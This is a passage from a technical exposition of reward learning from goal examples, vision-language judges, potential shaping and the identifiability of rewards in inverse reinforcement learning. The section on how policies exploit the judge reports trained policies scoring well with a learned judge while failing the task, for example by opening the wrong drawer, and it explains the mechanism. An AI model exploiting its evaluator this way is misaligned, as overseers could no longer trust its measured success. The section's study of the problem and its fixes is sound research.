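With eight blocks, the agent usually began to build the right pattern, but the extra blocks got in its way and it couldn't recover. This suggests that it often interpreted the instruction correctly but failed at moving the blocks, although the experiment did not measure the discriminator's accuracy separately.

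Selecting one agent out of ten used no human judgements, so a user without a reward function could do the same. However, the 58 per cent is the result of a favourable run, not an average. The selection is also risky because an agent can collect a lot of reward by finding states that the discriminator wrongly accepts. The human check was meant to catch such cases.

AGILE trained on 100,000 goal states, roughly 0.03 per cent of the instructions' 390 million or so. The task is easier than that fraction suggests, because most of the states differ only in where the agent is standing and where the other four blocks are, and neither matters. Each correct placement of the coloured blocks accounts for almost 300,000 states. Without the irrelevant details, there are 434 placements in each of three colours, or 1,302 in all, and the training set held about 77 examples of each on average. The discriminator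 was not told which details to ignore and had to learn this.

A computer program generated the goal states by placing the patterns at random, and the pictures had the same style and viewpoint as the ones the agent saw. Photographs taken by people would differ from a robot's camera images in many ways. Xu and Denil point out that a discriminator can use a trivial difference such as lighting to tell the expert's images from the agent's, in which case it learns nothing about the task. Bahdanau and colleagues also expected problems in realistic settings because the expert and the robot may see the scene from different angles, and the robot's arm may appear only in the robot's pictures.

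They also limited AGILE to instructions that describe a final state, which excludes some ordinary instructions. "Put the green ball next to the red key" and "put the red key next to the green ball" can lead to the same final picture, although the agent has to move a different object in each case. The meaning of "pick up the box in front of you" depends on where the agent was standing at the start. BabyAI includes instructions of both kinds, so Żołna and colleagues gave their discriminator a memory and trained it on whole episodes.

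## Other ways to learn from examples of outcomes

AGILE's agent learns by trial and error how to carry out an instruction while the discriminator is still learning what the instruction means. *From Language to Goals* (Fu, Korattikara and colleagues, 2019) separated the two problems by using simulated houses whose dynamics were known exactly. A planner could compute the best route for any reward, so the network only had to learn what the instructions meant.

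### Instructions in unfamiliar houses

The instructions had the form "go to X" or "move X to Y". The route to the fruit bowl differs from house to house, but a reward for "go to the fruit bowl" only has to detect fruit bowls. A single network takes the instruction and a view of the agent's surroundings, with every object already labeled, and outputs a reward.

Training uses ten full demonstrations per task and the maximum-causal-entropy method. The researchers trained the network on 1,004 tasks and tested it on 236 new tasks in the same houses and 173 tasks in new houses. This table gives the success rates:

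| Method | Training tasks | New tasks, same houses | New houses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy cloned from optimal actions | 40.3% | 19.6% | 8.5% |
| AGILE | 18.0% | 16.8% | 15.1% |
| Ho and Ermon's discriminator, with the planner | 66.9% | 49.8% | 28.3% |
| The new method | 66.9% | 51.9% | 36.4% |
| Network trained on the true reward | 86.1% | 74.1% | 65.7% |

The comparison with AGILE is uneven because AGILE had to learn its policy by reinforcement learning, while the three methods below it in the table used the planner. Ho and Ermon's discriminator, which also used the planner, did as well as the new method on the training tasks but worse in new houses, where its scores worked less well as a reward.

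The new method's results also depend on having the planner at test time. When an agent instead had to learn from the reward by ordinary reinforcement learning, it succeeded in new houses only 8 per cent of the time. The network trained on the true reward did little better, at 9.2 per cent, so most of the difficulty lay in finding the goal. With extra guidance computed from the true dynamics, the success rate rose to 57.5 per cent for the network trained on the true reward but only 14.9 per cent for the new method. Fu and colleagues suspect that small, meaningless variations in the learned reward mislead an agent that has not yet found the goal. A common error was to reward the agent for carrying an object to the right place without putting it down.

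Zhou and Small (2020), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Goals*, trained a reward function and a policy together adversarially. To help both generalise, they used another model to write new goals for recorded routes.

### Success as an event

Collecting ten demonstrations per task takes skill and time. *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (Fu, Singh and colleagues, 2018) uses only examples of success states, as AGILE does, but derives its method from inverse reinforcement learning. It treats success as an event that happens at each step with some probability p(s, a), and uses the logarithm of this probability in place of the reward.

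The user then chooses when the event should happen: at every step, at one particular step, or at least once. For "at least once", the value of an action is

Q(s, a) = log[p(s, a) + (1 − p(s, a)) E[exp(V(s′))]]

Inside the brackets is the chance of succeeding now, plus the chance of failing now and succeeding later.

Suppose one plan gives a robot a 90 per cent chance of success at the first step and 10 per cent at the second, while another gives it 50 per cent at both. If the robot has to succeed only once, as when reaching a target, the first plan is better, with a probability of 0.91 against 0.75. If it has to succeed at both steps, as when balancing a unicycle, the second plan is better, with a probability of 0.25 against 0.09.

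Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning corresponds to an expert who triggers the event at every step, so it needs whole demonstrations. If the event only has to happen once, examples of states where it happened are enough. The method learns p with the same kind of discriminator as adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, and keeps taking new negative examples from the agent's current behaviour.

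Fu and colleagues compared this with a classifier trained once, on success states and states from random behaviour, and then left unchanged. The table gives the agent's final distance from the goal when success had to happen at least once:

| Task | Success examples | Fixed classifier | Event method | True reward, 1 inside the goal region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 1,000 | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
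| Walking "ant" | 500 | 3.93 | 0.62 | 1.01 |
| Pushing an object | 10,000 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

The ant started three metres from its goal and ended up further away when trained with the fixed classifier. An agent in training reaches states that random behaviour never produces, and a fixed classifier may wrongly classify some of them as successes. On the two harder tasks, the event method even worked better than training on the true reward, which gives no guidance outside the goal region.

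### Learning the value without the reward

Eysenbach, Levine and Salakhutdinov (2021), in *Replacing Rewards with Examples*, left out the reward altogether. Their method, recursive classification of examples, trains a classifier C(s, a) to predict whether success lies ahead. The ratio F = C/(1 − C) is the probability of success at a future moment, with nearer moments counting more. It satisfies

F(s, a) = (1 − γ)p(success | s) + γE[F(s′, a′)]

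This has the same form as the equation for Q. In the three-state world, if C always counts as success and A and B never do, then F for going right is 1 in C, 0.9 in B and 0.81 in A. These are the values 10, 9 and 8.1 divided by ten.

To learn F, the method labels success examples 1 and every other recorded move γF′/(1 + γF′), where F′ is the current estimate for the next state. A move from B to C eventually gets the label 0.9/1.9, or about 0.47. Early in training, F′ is close to zero almost everywhere. As training continues, higher labels spread backwards from the success examples.

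With 200 success examples per task, a simulated robot learned to hammer in a nail and to pick objects out of a bin. No rival method, including the event method, made any progress on either task. However, F, like Q, depends on the dynamics, so it would fail if the controls were swapped, as a cloned policy does.

Eysenbach and colleagues also point out that success examples can't tell us how reliably a state counts as success. By Bayes' rule, that probability is

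p(success | s) = p(s | success) × p(success) / p(s)

and the examples supply only the first factor. Suppose 80 photographs of successful tidying show a cup on the upper shelf and 20 show one on the lower shelf. If the person had put cups on the upper shelf 100 times and on the lower shelf 20 times, the success rates would be 80 and 100 per cent. If the numbers were 80 and 100, the rates would be 100 and 20 per cent.

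The method usually assumes that the person visits states as often as the robot does. If the person tidies at eye level and the robot works near the floor, this assumption fails, and the robot would conclude that high shelves are better. A more cautious version plans for the worst possible visiting frequencies, which pushes the agent to reach many of the success examples instead of only the easiest.

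### Matching an instruction to a change

Adding a picture from before the action can show which object the robot moved, which you can't tell from a picture of the end state alone. In this field, "goal pair" therefore also means a start state together with an end state. *Goal representations for instruction following* (He and Myers, 2023) describes GRIF, which matches instructions to such pairs.

One network turns the instruction into a list of numbers, and another does the same for the two images. Training makes the lists similar when the instruction describes the change between the images and dissimilar when it doesn't. At first, the networks only matched instructions to the right scene, so the researchers took up to half of the mismatched examples from the same scene. This forced the networks to rely on what had changed.

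A policy network then takes either list as its goal. Any recording can supply a start and an end image, so the robot could learn from 47,000 recordings without instructions in addition to 7,000 with them. In tests on 15 real kitchen tasks, a policy trained only on the recordings with instructions completed none, while GRIF handled new instructions better than the other methods. GRIF produces a policy but no reward function. Myers and He also concede that it is poorly suited to instructions about how to do something, such as "pour the water slowly".

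### Vision-language models as judges

All these methods need examples for training. Since about 2023, researchers have increasingly used vision-language models, which are already trained on huge collections of images and text. Given a recording of a robot and the instruction it was given, such a model can classify the attempt as a success or failure.

*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 such judges on 2,197 robot attempts from 14 sources. The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, had a balanced accuracy of 0.77. This is the average of two shares, the successes judged correctly and the failures judged correctly, and guessing would score 0.5. Gemini 3 Flash dates from 2025, and newer models may do better. Judges did well when they could see which object had moved and poorly when success depended on contact, such as whether a peg was fully in its hole. None scored above 0.60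 on assembly tasks.

All five judges built specifically to detect robot failures scored below the general models they started from, though two of them only marginally. One had a published accuracy of 80.6 per cent, but it labels almost every attempt a failure, and about 80 per cent of the attempts in that earlier test were failures. Cropping the video to the part that decides the outcome raised the best judge's score by 2.3 points.

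Navasardyan and colleagues also describe a tendency to assume success when the evidence is unclear, although they base this on an informal reading of one model's reasoning. Similarly, *VLAW* (2026) found that a model asked for a plain yes or no accepted too many failures, and that counting an attempt as a success only when the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8 reduced the errors.

Even an imperfect judge can train a robot. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, trained a judge to give scores from 1, no success, to 5, perfect completion. Most of their recordings showed successes, so they made failures by pairing videos with the wrong instruction or cutting them off early. They then used the scores to train a real robot arm, with these success rates over 20 trials:

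| Source of the reward | Moving a toy monkey | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward | 50% | 80% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |

In simulation, robots learned much better from a learned progress score than from a learned judgment of success or failure. RoboReward made the smallest errors of 22 models on Lee and colleagues' own benchmark but scored only 0.62 on FailBench.

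### How policies exploit the judge

A judge's average accuracy can mislead because training changes which attempts it scores. Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) report in *SOLE-R1* that policies trained on rewards from GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro quickly learned behaviour that the model rated as successful but that actually failed. Their own judge, trained on both failed and successful attempts, estimates progress step by step. Robots that started from random behaviour learned 24 of 40 tasks with this judge, compared with fewer than ten with the other judges.

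Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, measured one such exploit closely. A simulated robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, and a judge called Robometer supplied the reward. Robometer scored a random success above a random failure 85 per cent of the time, but it scored a success above an attempt that opened the wrong drawer only 54 per cent of the time. This table shows how much training changed the results, in percentage points:

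| Reward | Success | Failures that opened the wrong drawer | All attempts that opened the wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 | +15.7 |
| The simulator's record of task completion | +13.9 | +1.6 | +5.0 |
| Robometer, with other objects put back | +14.1 | +1.9 | +4.7 |

On a real robot, the policy trained with Robometer opened the wrong drawer and failed the task in 24.2 per cent of trials, up from 8.3 per cent before training. The judge's accuracy and the rising success rate alone would not have revealed this problem.

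This happens because of the failures that the judge scores lowest. This kind of training usually penalises a policy for moving far from its starting point. The ideal policy under this penalty multiplies the original probability of each attempt by exp(βR), where R is the judge's score, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

At first, 17 per cent of attempts succeeded, with an average score of 0.64. Another 14 per cent opened the wrong drawer and failed, with an average of 0.61. The rest achieved little and averaged about 0.18. If every attempt scored its group's average and β were 2, successes would rise to 30 per cent and wrong-drawer failures to 23 per cent, while low-scoring failures would become less common.

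With small changes to the policy, a type of failure therefore becomes more common if it scores above the average of the attempts it can replace. Luo and colleagues turned this into a check that needs only the starting policy's attempts. The check was right in all nine of their studies, including seven where it was made before training. Their repair, in the last row of the table, puts every object the instruction doesn't mention back in its original place, makes new pictures and has Robometer score those.

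### Rewards written as code

A person can't easily see what a neural network rewards. Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, had a language model write the reward as a Python program:

1. The language model reads expert demonstrations and recordings of random behaviour, and writes several candidate programs. It can first mark which of the expert's states accomplish the task and treat the others as negative examples.
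2. The programs that best separate positive from negative states survive. The language model sees the states that a program scores wrongly and rewrites the code.
3. An agent trains on the best program, and its behaviour can supply new negative examples.

In the BabyAI grid world, the researchers used only the last state of each demonstration as a positive example. With eight demonstrations per task, an agent trained with one program for many tasks reached 92 per cent success, compared with 95 per cent for an agent trained with the true reward. Generative adversarial imitation learning reached 31 per cent with 2,000 demonstrations per task. On a new task, opening a matching door, the program's agent reached 35 per cent and the true reward's agent 79 per cent. The programs still separated the test examples perfectly, so a program can identify the goal correctly and yet give an agent too little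 guidance towards it.

The language model did mark goal states in a test on Android phones, where the tasks included setting a timer. The negative examples there came from other apps, so a program could reject many of them just by checking which app was open. Sapora and colleagues note that code handles raw images poorly. Where code does work, though, a person can read it and see what it doesn't check.

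### What an example of the goal leaves out

Suppose a household robot has to put a cup on the table, and its goal pairs contain photographs of cups on tables. It can take ten steps around a vase, or six steps along a route that knocks the vase over at the third. The table uses AGILE's reward of 1 for each step in a goal state and a discount factor of 0.9:

| Route | Return from the goal alone | Return with a penalty of 10 for the vase |
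|---|---|---|
| Around the vase | 3.49 | 3.49 |
| Through the vase | 5.31 | −1.98 |

A robot that has learned the goal perfectly will still break the vase. Any penalty above about 2.5 for breaking it would prevent this, but we can't infer from photographs of cups whether the penalty should be 0, 2 or 2,000, or how bad a longer route is. The robot prefers shorter routes because of the discount factor, which the designer chose.

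Including the vase in the photographs may help. If it is intact in all of them, a discriminator might learn to require an intact vase, but it might also learn to require that a chair stay exactly where it was. Luo and colleagues tried withholding the reward whenever the robot moved an object that the instruction didn't name, but this failed because successful attempts also nudged the other drawers. The fix that worked for them would be too lenient in a case like this one, because it would put the vase back on its stand before the judge evaluated the room.

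A reward of 0 or 1 also treats all failures alike. A cup left on the kitchen counter and a cup smashed on the floor both get a reward of 0. RoboReward's five levels distinguish a near miss from a complete failure, but they measure how much of the task is done. A cup one centimetre inside the table's edge and a cup one centimetre beyond it are almost the same distance from the goal, but the second cup will fall and break.

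Goal pairs also do not rank one instruction against another. The goal states for "bring my medicine" and "straighten the cushions" all have a reward of 1, so a robot with time for only one task has no reason to choose the medicine.

### Evidence from routes and rooms

One option is to collect demonstrations as well as outcomes. Suppose an expert takes the long route around the vase, and choices follow the maximum-entropy model. An expert who didn't care about the vase would take that route about 14 per cent of the time, and one who put the penalty at 10 would take it 99.6 per cent of the time. A single demonstration therefore multiplies the odds that the expert put the penalty at 10, rather than not caring about the vase, by about seven. It doesn't show whether the expert was protecting the vase or avoiding a slippery floor.

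The learner has to treat whole demonstrations differently from examples of success. Eysenbach and colleagues found that their method failed when they gave it whole demonstrations as success examples. Most states in a demonstration only lead up to success.

Rohin Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, described a way to infer what people want without demonstrations. People have usually lived in a room before a robot arrives and have already arranged it to suit themselves. The learner models what the residents could have done in the past under each possible reward to find which rewards make the room's present state likely.

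After a resident has carried a cup to the table five times, the probability that the vase is still intact is about 1 in 20,000 if the resident didn't care about it, and 98 per cent if the penalty was 10. The intact vase is therefore strong evidence that the resident has been walking around it. The calculation requires a model of how people behave, knowledge of the dynamics and an estimate of how long people have been acting in the room. It also works only for things people could easily have disturbed, because a vase in a corner where nobody walks would be intact whether or not anyone cared about it.

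## What an expert's behaviour leaves undetermined

Researchers call a reward partially identifiable when several different rewards fit even unlimited data equally well. For example, another year of watching people in a room would not show whether any of them cared about a vase in the corner.

Even a learner that knows the dynamics, has unlimited demonstrations and has exactly the right model of how the expert's reward produces behaviour cannot fully determine the reward. If a perfect expert always goes right, the learner cannot tell whether the expert is seeking C or fleeing A. A noisy expert's mistakes reveal more, but a large family of changes to the reward would leave those mistakes unchanged.

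### Potential shaping

This family comes from work on training agents faster. A programmer can add rewards that guide an agent towards its goal, but badly chosen ones change what the agent learns to do. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describes an agent that learned to ride a simulated bicycle in circles because of such a reward.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a kind of extra reward that is always safe. The programmer picks any function Φ of the state, called a potential, and changes the reward for moving from s to s′ to

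R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent gains potential when it enters a state and gives it back when it leaves. Over a whole trajectory, the extra terms cancel:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

The remainder depends only on where the agent starts, so all policies lose the same amount and the best one stays the best. All the Q-values in a state s fall by Φ(s). The softmax rule depends only on the differences between them, so a softmax expert also behaves as before. Ng and colleagues proved that any other kind of change to the reward, except multiplying it by a positive number, can alter the best policy in some tasks.

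For the three-state world, take a potential of 10 on B and 0 elsewhere, with the usual discount factor of 0.9:

| Move | True reward | Extra reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, left (stays in A) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A, right (to B) | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| B, left (to A) | 0 | −10 | −10 |
| B, right (to C) | 0 | −10 | −10 |
| C, left (to B) | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| C, right (stays in C) | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Read literally, the last column describes someone who loves entering B and hates leaving it. In C, going left now earns ten times as much as staying. But an agent that steps back into B loses 10 on the next move, which is worth 9 after discounting and cancels the extra reward. The Q-values in C are still 10 for going right and 9.1 for going left. In B they are −1 and −2.71, which differ by 1.71 as before. The best policy is still to go right everywhere.

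### A reward that fits any softmax expert

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out every reward that fits an expert who follows the maximum-causal-entropy model. With the inverse temperature set to 1, these are exactly the rewards of the form

R(s, a) = log π(a | s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′) | s, a]

where v can be any function of the state. Whatever function the learner picks becomes the expert's soft value function under the resulting reward. Economists had known this for their own models since 2002, when, according to Kang, Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar proved an equivalent result.

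The simplest choice is v = 0, which leaves the reward log π(a | s). This reward fits if the soft values it produces are also 0. The soft value of a state is the log of the summed exponentials of its Q-values. If future states have soft value 0, the Q-values equal the rewards, which are log-probabilities. Their exponentials are the action probabilities, which add up to 1, so the state's soft value is log 1 = 0, as assumed. The softmax rule then returns π.

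This works for any softmax expert in any environment. If an expert goes right in B 85 per cent of the time, the reward for going right there is log 0.85. This reward fits the expert's behaviour perfectly, but it only restates how often the expert takes each action.

For an expert who wants to be in C, three choices of v give these rewards, rounded to one decimal place:

| v for (A, B, C) | A: left, right | B: left, right | C: left, right |
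|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | −1.1, −0.4 | −1.9, −0.2 | −1.3, −0.3 |
| (11.1, 11.9, 13.1) | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| (11.1, 1.9, 13.1) | 0, 9 | −10, −10 | 10, 1 |

The second row is the true reward and the third is the shaped one. All three rewards produce identical behaviour, including how often each slip occurs. Each is a shaped version of the others, since changing v has the same effect as adding a potential.

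Cao and colleagues explain the result by counting. A reward function in this world consists of six numbers, one for each pair of state and action. The policy supplies only three, because the two probabilities in each state must add up to 1. That leaves three numbers free, one for each state. With n states and k actions, n of the nk numbers stay free however long anyone watches the expert.

### Rewiring the corridor

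Suppose a learner has inferred the shaped reward and stored it as one number for each state and action. Someone then changes the corridor so that going left from C leads to A instead of B.

Under the shaped reward, an agent in C does best by going round in a circle. It earns 10 for going left to A, 9 for going right to B, and −10 for going right to C. After discounting, one round is worth 10 + 8.1 − 8.1 = 10, and repeating it for ever is worth 10/(1 − 0.9³), or about 36.9. Staying in C is worth only 10.

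| Behaviour, starting in C | Shaped reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in C | 10 | 10 |
| Go round in a circle | 36.9 | 3.7 |

The agent therefore leaves the one place the expert wanted to be. In the old corridor, the later penalty for leaving B offset the extra 9 for going left from C. In the new one, going left from C takes the agent to A, so it receives that bonus and a second one for entering B, but only one penalty for leaving B.

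Ng and colleagues' guarantee still holds if someone recalculates the extra reward for the new move. A and C both have a potential of 0, so going left from C would earn 1, and the agent would stay. But this requires knowing which part of the stored reward comes from the potential, and the expert's behaviour doesn't show that.

A less patient agent can choose the wrong behaviour even in the original corridor. With a discount factor of 0.8, moving back and forth between C and B is worth 5.6 under the stored shaped reward, compared with 5 for staying in C. Under the true reward, moving back and forth is worth only 2.8.

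### What different kinds of data can't detect

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, built a framework for comparing this kind of ambiguity across data sources. They first group all the rewards that would produce the same data. When the data is a softmax expert's behaviour in the original corridor, the true reward, the shaped reward and the log-policy reward are in the same group.

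They then group rewards by the result they give in a particular use, such as computing the best policy. The data are sufficient for that use if all rewards that produce the same data give the same result. The softmax expert's behaviour is sufficient for finding the best policy in the original corridor but not in the rewired one, where the best policy is to go round in a circle under the shaped reward and to stay under the true reward.

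This table gives some of their results for unlimited data:

| Data | Changes to the reward that the data can't detect |
|---|---|
| Policy of a perfect expert | Any change that keeps the same actions best in every state |
| Policy of a softmax expert | Potential shaping, and moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action |
| Noisy comparisons of any two pieces of trajectory | Only changes to the reward for impossible moves |
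| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Shaping with the same potential in every starting state, and changes to moves the agent can never reach |
| Error-free comparisons of any two pieces of trajectory | Multiplying the reward by a positive number, changes for impossible moves and, in some tasks, much more |

The first row is for a perfect expert that sometimes takes each of the best actions when several are equally good. The second row covers both softmax models, one using the ordinary Q-function and the other using Q_soft. An expert of either kind weighs an action by its average reward. If an action leads to one of two states with equal probability, adding 5 to the reward for one outcome and subtracting 5 from the other doesn't change what the expert does.

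Comparisons can reveal more than demonstrations. Suppose a person chooses between one step in C and no step, and makes mistakes according to the softmax rule with β = 1. If the person picks the step 73 per cent of the time, its reward must be log(0.73/0.27), or about 1. Repeating this for every possible move would recover the whole reward, leaving no potential undetermined.

However, people usually compare longer stretches of behaviour. If every trajectory starts in A and goes on for ever, the comparisons again can't reveal the potential of 10 on B, because it changes no trajectory's total. A learner trained on any number of such comparisons could still learn the reward that makes the agent circle.

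Errors in the comparisons are useful because someone who never makes a mistake reveals which of two options is better but not by how much. In the earlier choice between a safe option worth 3 and a gamble that pays 5 or 0 with equal probability, an error-free judge ranks winning above the safe option and the safe option above losing. The ranking would be the same if winning were worth 500, but the right decision would change from playing safe to gambling. Asking the judge to compare the safe option with the gamble itself would help, because comparisons between lotteries determine the sizes of the differences up to a common scale.

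Skalse and colleagues point out that the advantage of noisy comparisons depends heavily on having unlimited data and on errors that follow exactly this pattern. They also prove that combining two kinds of data reduces the ambiguity whenever each would reveal a change in the reward function that the other wouldn't. But within a single environment, most kinds of data leave similar aspects of the reward function undetermined.

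### When the reward moves to new dynamics

Skalse and colleagues' most pessimistic result concerns rewards inferred under one set of dynamics and used under another. For each action the change affects, we can choose any average reward, and some reward function will produce all of those averages under the new dynamics while still fitting the original data perfectly. The theorem covers every kind of data that can be calculated from the Q-function, including the behaviour of perfect and softmax experts.

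The dynamics don't have to differ by much. Going left from C might always lead to B while the learner is collecting data, but lead to A one time in a hundred where the agent will work. The learner never sees a move from C to A, so any reward for that move fits the data. If that reward is 5,000, going left from C earns about 51 on average, and the agent will keep leaving C. A robot trained in a simulator faces the same problem, since no simulator matches the real world exactly.

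The proof requires rewards that depend on the next state as well as on the state and action. Without that dependence, a reward function cannot assign 5,000 to one rare outcome, and the theorem no longer applies. Potential shaping is still possible. When each action has only one possible outcome, a reward that depends only on the state and action can include any potential, as in the rewired corridor.

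The theorem shows that a very bad reward can fit the data, but it doesn't show that a learner will choose it. Most learners favour small or smooth rewards and would never produce a value of 5,000. But the agent's behaviour in the new environment then depends on this bias and not on anything the expert did.

### Watching the expert in two environments

The most direct remedy is to observe the expert under different conditions. If the two controls in the three-state world are swapped, an expert who wants to be in C starts pressing "left", while one who likes pressing "right" keeps doing so. The log-policy reward fits either version of the world, but not both.

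Cao and colleagues prove that two environments are enough to determine the reward up to an added constant, as long as they differ in the right way. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains when two environments are not enough. If shaping the true reward with one potential in the first environment and another in the second produces the same reward, that shaped reward fits both sets of data.

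The original corridor and the one with swapped controls pass this test, and the reward can be recovered by solving a set of linear equations. The original corridor and the rewired one fail it. If C has a potential of 10 and A and B have 0, the shaped reward for going left from C is −9 in both corridors, because the move leads to B in one and A in the other, and these have the same potential. The shaped rewards for all the other moves match too. An expert who gets 9 for going right in B, −9 for going left in C and 0 for everything else would therefore behave exactly like the true expert in both corridors.

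A second expert with the same reward but a different discount factor can also help determine the reward. In the original corridor, an expert with a discount factor of 0.9 and one with 0.5 would together determine it. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) studies experts who share a reward but differ in their dynamics or discount factors. The learner has to know the discount factors and be correct in assuming that the experts share a reward.

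With real data, the environments have to differ substantially. The learner can only estimate how often the expert takes each action, and Cao and colleagues warn that the equations must be well conditioned, so that small errors in these estimates don't cause large errors in the inferred reward. Two nearly identical corridors could be enough to determine the reward in theory, but a thousand demonstrations in them could still produce a useless estimate.

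How much feedback reveals about a reward also depends on the environment. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) compares two grid worlds with the same features in different layouts. Even with unlimited feedback, more rewards remain possible in the second grid than in the first. A reward learned in the first grid works in both, but one learned only in the second can fail in the first.

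A known deadline can replace the second environment. Suppose the expert starts in A and has exactly three moves, after which no more reward can be earned. On the last move, an expert who wants to be in C no longer cares where the move leads and chooses at random, while an expert who likes pressing "right" still presses it more than half the time. By Cao and colleagues' conditions, three moves are enough here to determine the reward up to a constant. The reward has to stay the same throughout, and the learner needs many runs to see how the expert behaves at each step.

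### Fixing the reward of one action

Economists usually deal with the ambiguity by fixing the reward of an anchor action in each state, as Deep PQR does. Kang gives the example of John Rust's model of when to replace a bus engine. The model includes the cost of a new engine, so the researcher doesn't have to infer it from the replacements.

Kang describes the anchor as a normalisation and not a restriction, because for any policy there is a reward that satisfies the anchor. So even a wrong anchor can fit the original behaviour perfectly.

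Suppose a researcher studying the three-state world assumes that going left always earns 0. This is true in A and B, but in C every action earns 1. The calculation then gives 0.9 for going right in B, 0.9 for going right in C, and 0 for everything else. This reward reproduces the expert's behaviour exactly, but it rewards going right rather than being in C. If someone later changes C so that going left stays there and going right leads to A, an agent with this reward will go right and keep circling through the three states. Its true return from C will be 3.7, whereas staying in C would have earned it 10.

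*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) lets the researcher fix a weighted sum of the rewards in each state, such as their average, instead of the reward for one action. The researcher still has to supply the value of that sum. The learner first estimates the expert's policy with an ordinary classifier and then finds the Q-values by regression. In the paper's experiments, this method recovered rewards better than Deep PQR.

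### Several imperfect experts

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) combines demonstrations from experts who make different mistakes. For each expert, someone declares how far the expert's return falls short of the best possible return. The learner discards every reward under which the expert would fall short by more than that. Adding an expert never enlarges the set of remaining rewards, and the paper shows exactly when it shrinks the set.

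One of the paper's two guarantees relies on an expert who behaves almost optimally. The other only requires that the demonstrations cover enough of the task, so none of the experts has to be close to perfect. This is useful when many people do a job fairly well but nobody does it perfectly.

The method's results depend on the declared shortfalls. The expert who bumps into the wall once before heading right earns 7.29 when 8.1 is possible, a shortfall of 0.81. If someone declares that this expert is within 0.5 of the best, the learner rejects the true reward. Declaring a very large shortfall avoids this mistake but rules out few rewards. Kim and colleagues also need a rule for choosing among the rewards that remain.

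### Preferring simple rewards

A learner can also pick the simplest reward that fits the expert's behaviour. Ng and Russell's penalty on large rewards was an early version of this idea. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, applied the idea to experts whose aims change over time, such as a delivery driver who heads for customers in the morning and a charging station in the afternoon. The ambiguity is worse here because the reward can change at every step.

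Shehab and colleagues look for the reward with the fewest changes. Their algorithm works backwards from the end of the demonstration period, extending each stretch for as long as a single constant reward can explain it. When none can, it records a change and starts a new stretch. They prove that this greedy search always finds the smallest possible number of changes in reasonable time.

They also consider rewards built from as few features as possible when the features are not known in advance. This problem is harder, and they solve an approximate version. In tests on several grid worlds, their methods recovered rewards accurately and the results carried over to new conditions. However, these tests suit the methods' assumptions. If a driver's priorities shift gradually over the day, a search for the fewest changes may report one sudden switch.

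Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, use a least-squares criterion to select one of the rewards compatible with the expert's behaviour, and prove how quickly estimates of that reward improve with more data. They acknowledge that selecting one reward does not remove the ambiguity. More data will bring the learner closer to the selected reward, which may not be what the expert wants.

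### When the ambiguity does no harm

Many applications don't need these remedies. In the original corridor, an agent that uses the shaped reward moves right from every position, just as it would with the true reward. Skalse and colleagues find that, in a fixed environment, most kinds of data determine the reward well enough to compute the best policy. The main exception is error-free comparisons. An engineer who only wants a robot to repeat a task under the same conditions can therefore use any reward that fits the data.

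This assumes that the agent finds the best policy. Suppose three routes to an airport take 30, 31 and 90 minutes, and a perfect expert always takes the first. A reward that ranks the 90-minute route second fits this behaviour, but an agent that used this reward, missed the best route and took the second-ranked one would travel for an extra hour. Skalse and colleagues suggest that it may be safer to preserve the ranking of all policies, not just the best one. The problem is less serious with a softmax expert, because its occasional choices of the other routes show which is better, and potential shaping preserves the ranking.

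Some changes in conditions are harmless too. Rawat and Rust describe a study of car ownership in Denmark, where the tax on new cars had been very high for so long that past data could not show the effect of a lower one. Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues estimated what car owners want and simulated other tax rates. They predicted that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol would benefit most people, raise more revenue and reduce carbon dioxide emissions.

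In the simplest case, a tax changes the reward for some actions by a known amount and doesn't affect the dynamics. Two rewards that differ only by a potential still differ only by that potential after the same change, so they predict the same response to the tax. A rule that made cars wear out sooner would change the dynamics, and the forecast could then depend on which of the compatible rewards the researchers had chosen.

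## How errors in the model of the expert distort the reward

Misspecification is a mismatch between the learner's model of the expert and the expert's real behaviour. It can make the learner confident in a reward that the expert doesn't have, and more data can increase that confidence. Even with the right model, the learner can't fully determine the reward.

The softmax rule allows for mistakes, but it assumes that the more reward a mistake loses, the less often the expert makes it. People also regularly make serious mistakes in the same direction.

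### A doughnut shop on the way to lunch

Suppose someone sets out for a café seven steps away, on a road that passes a doughnut shop after five steps. Lunch at the café is worth 12 to this person and a doughnut is worth 8. The person discounts hyperbolically, which here means dividing a reward d steps away by 1 + d:

| Steps to the doughnut shop | Doughnut now seems worth | Café now seems worth |
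|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.33 | 1.50 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 4.00 | 3.00 |
| 0 | 8.00 | 4.00 |

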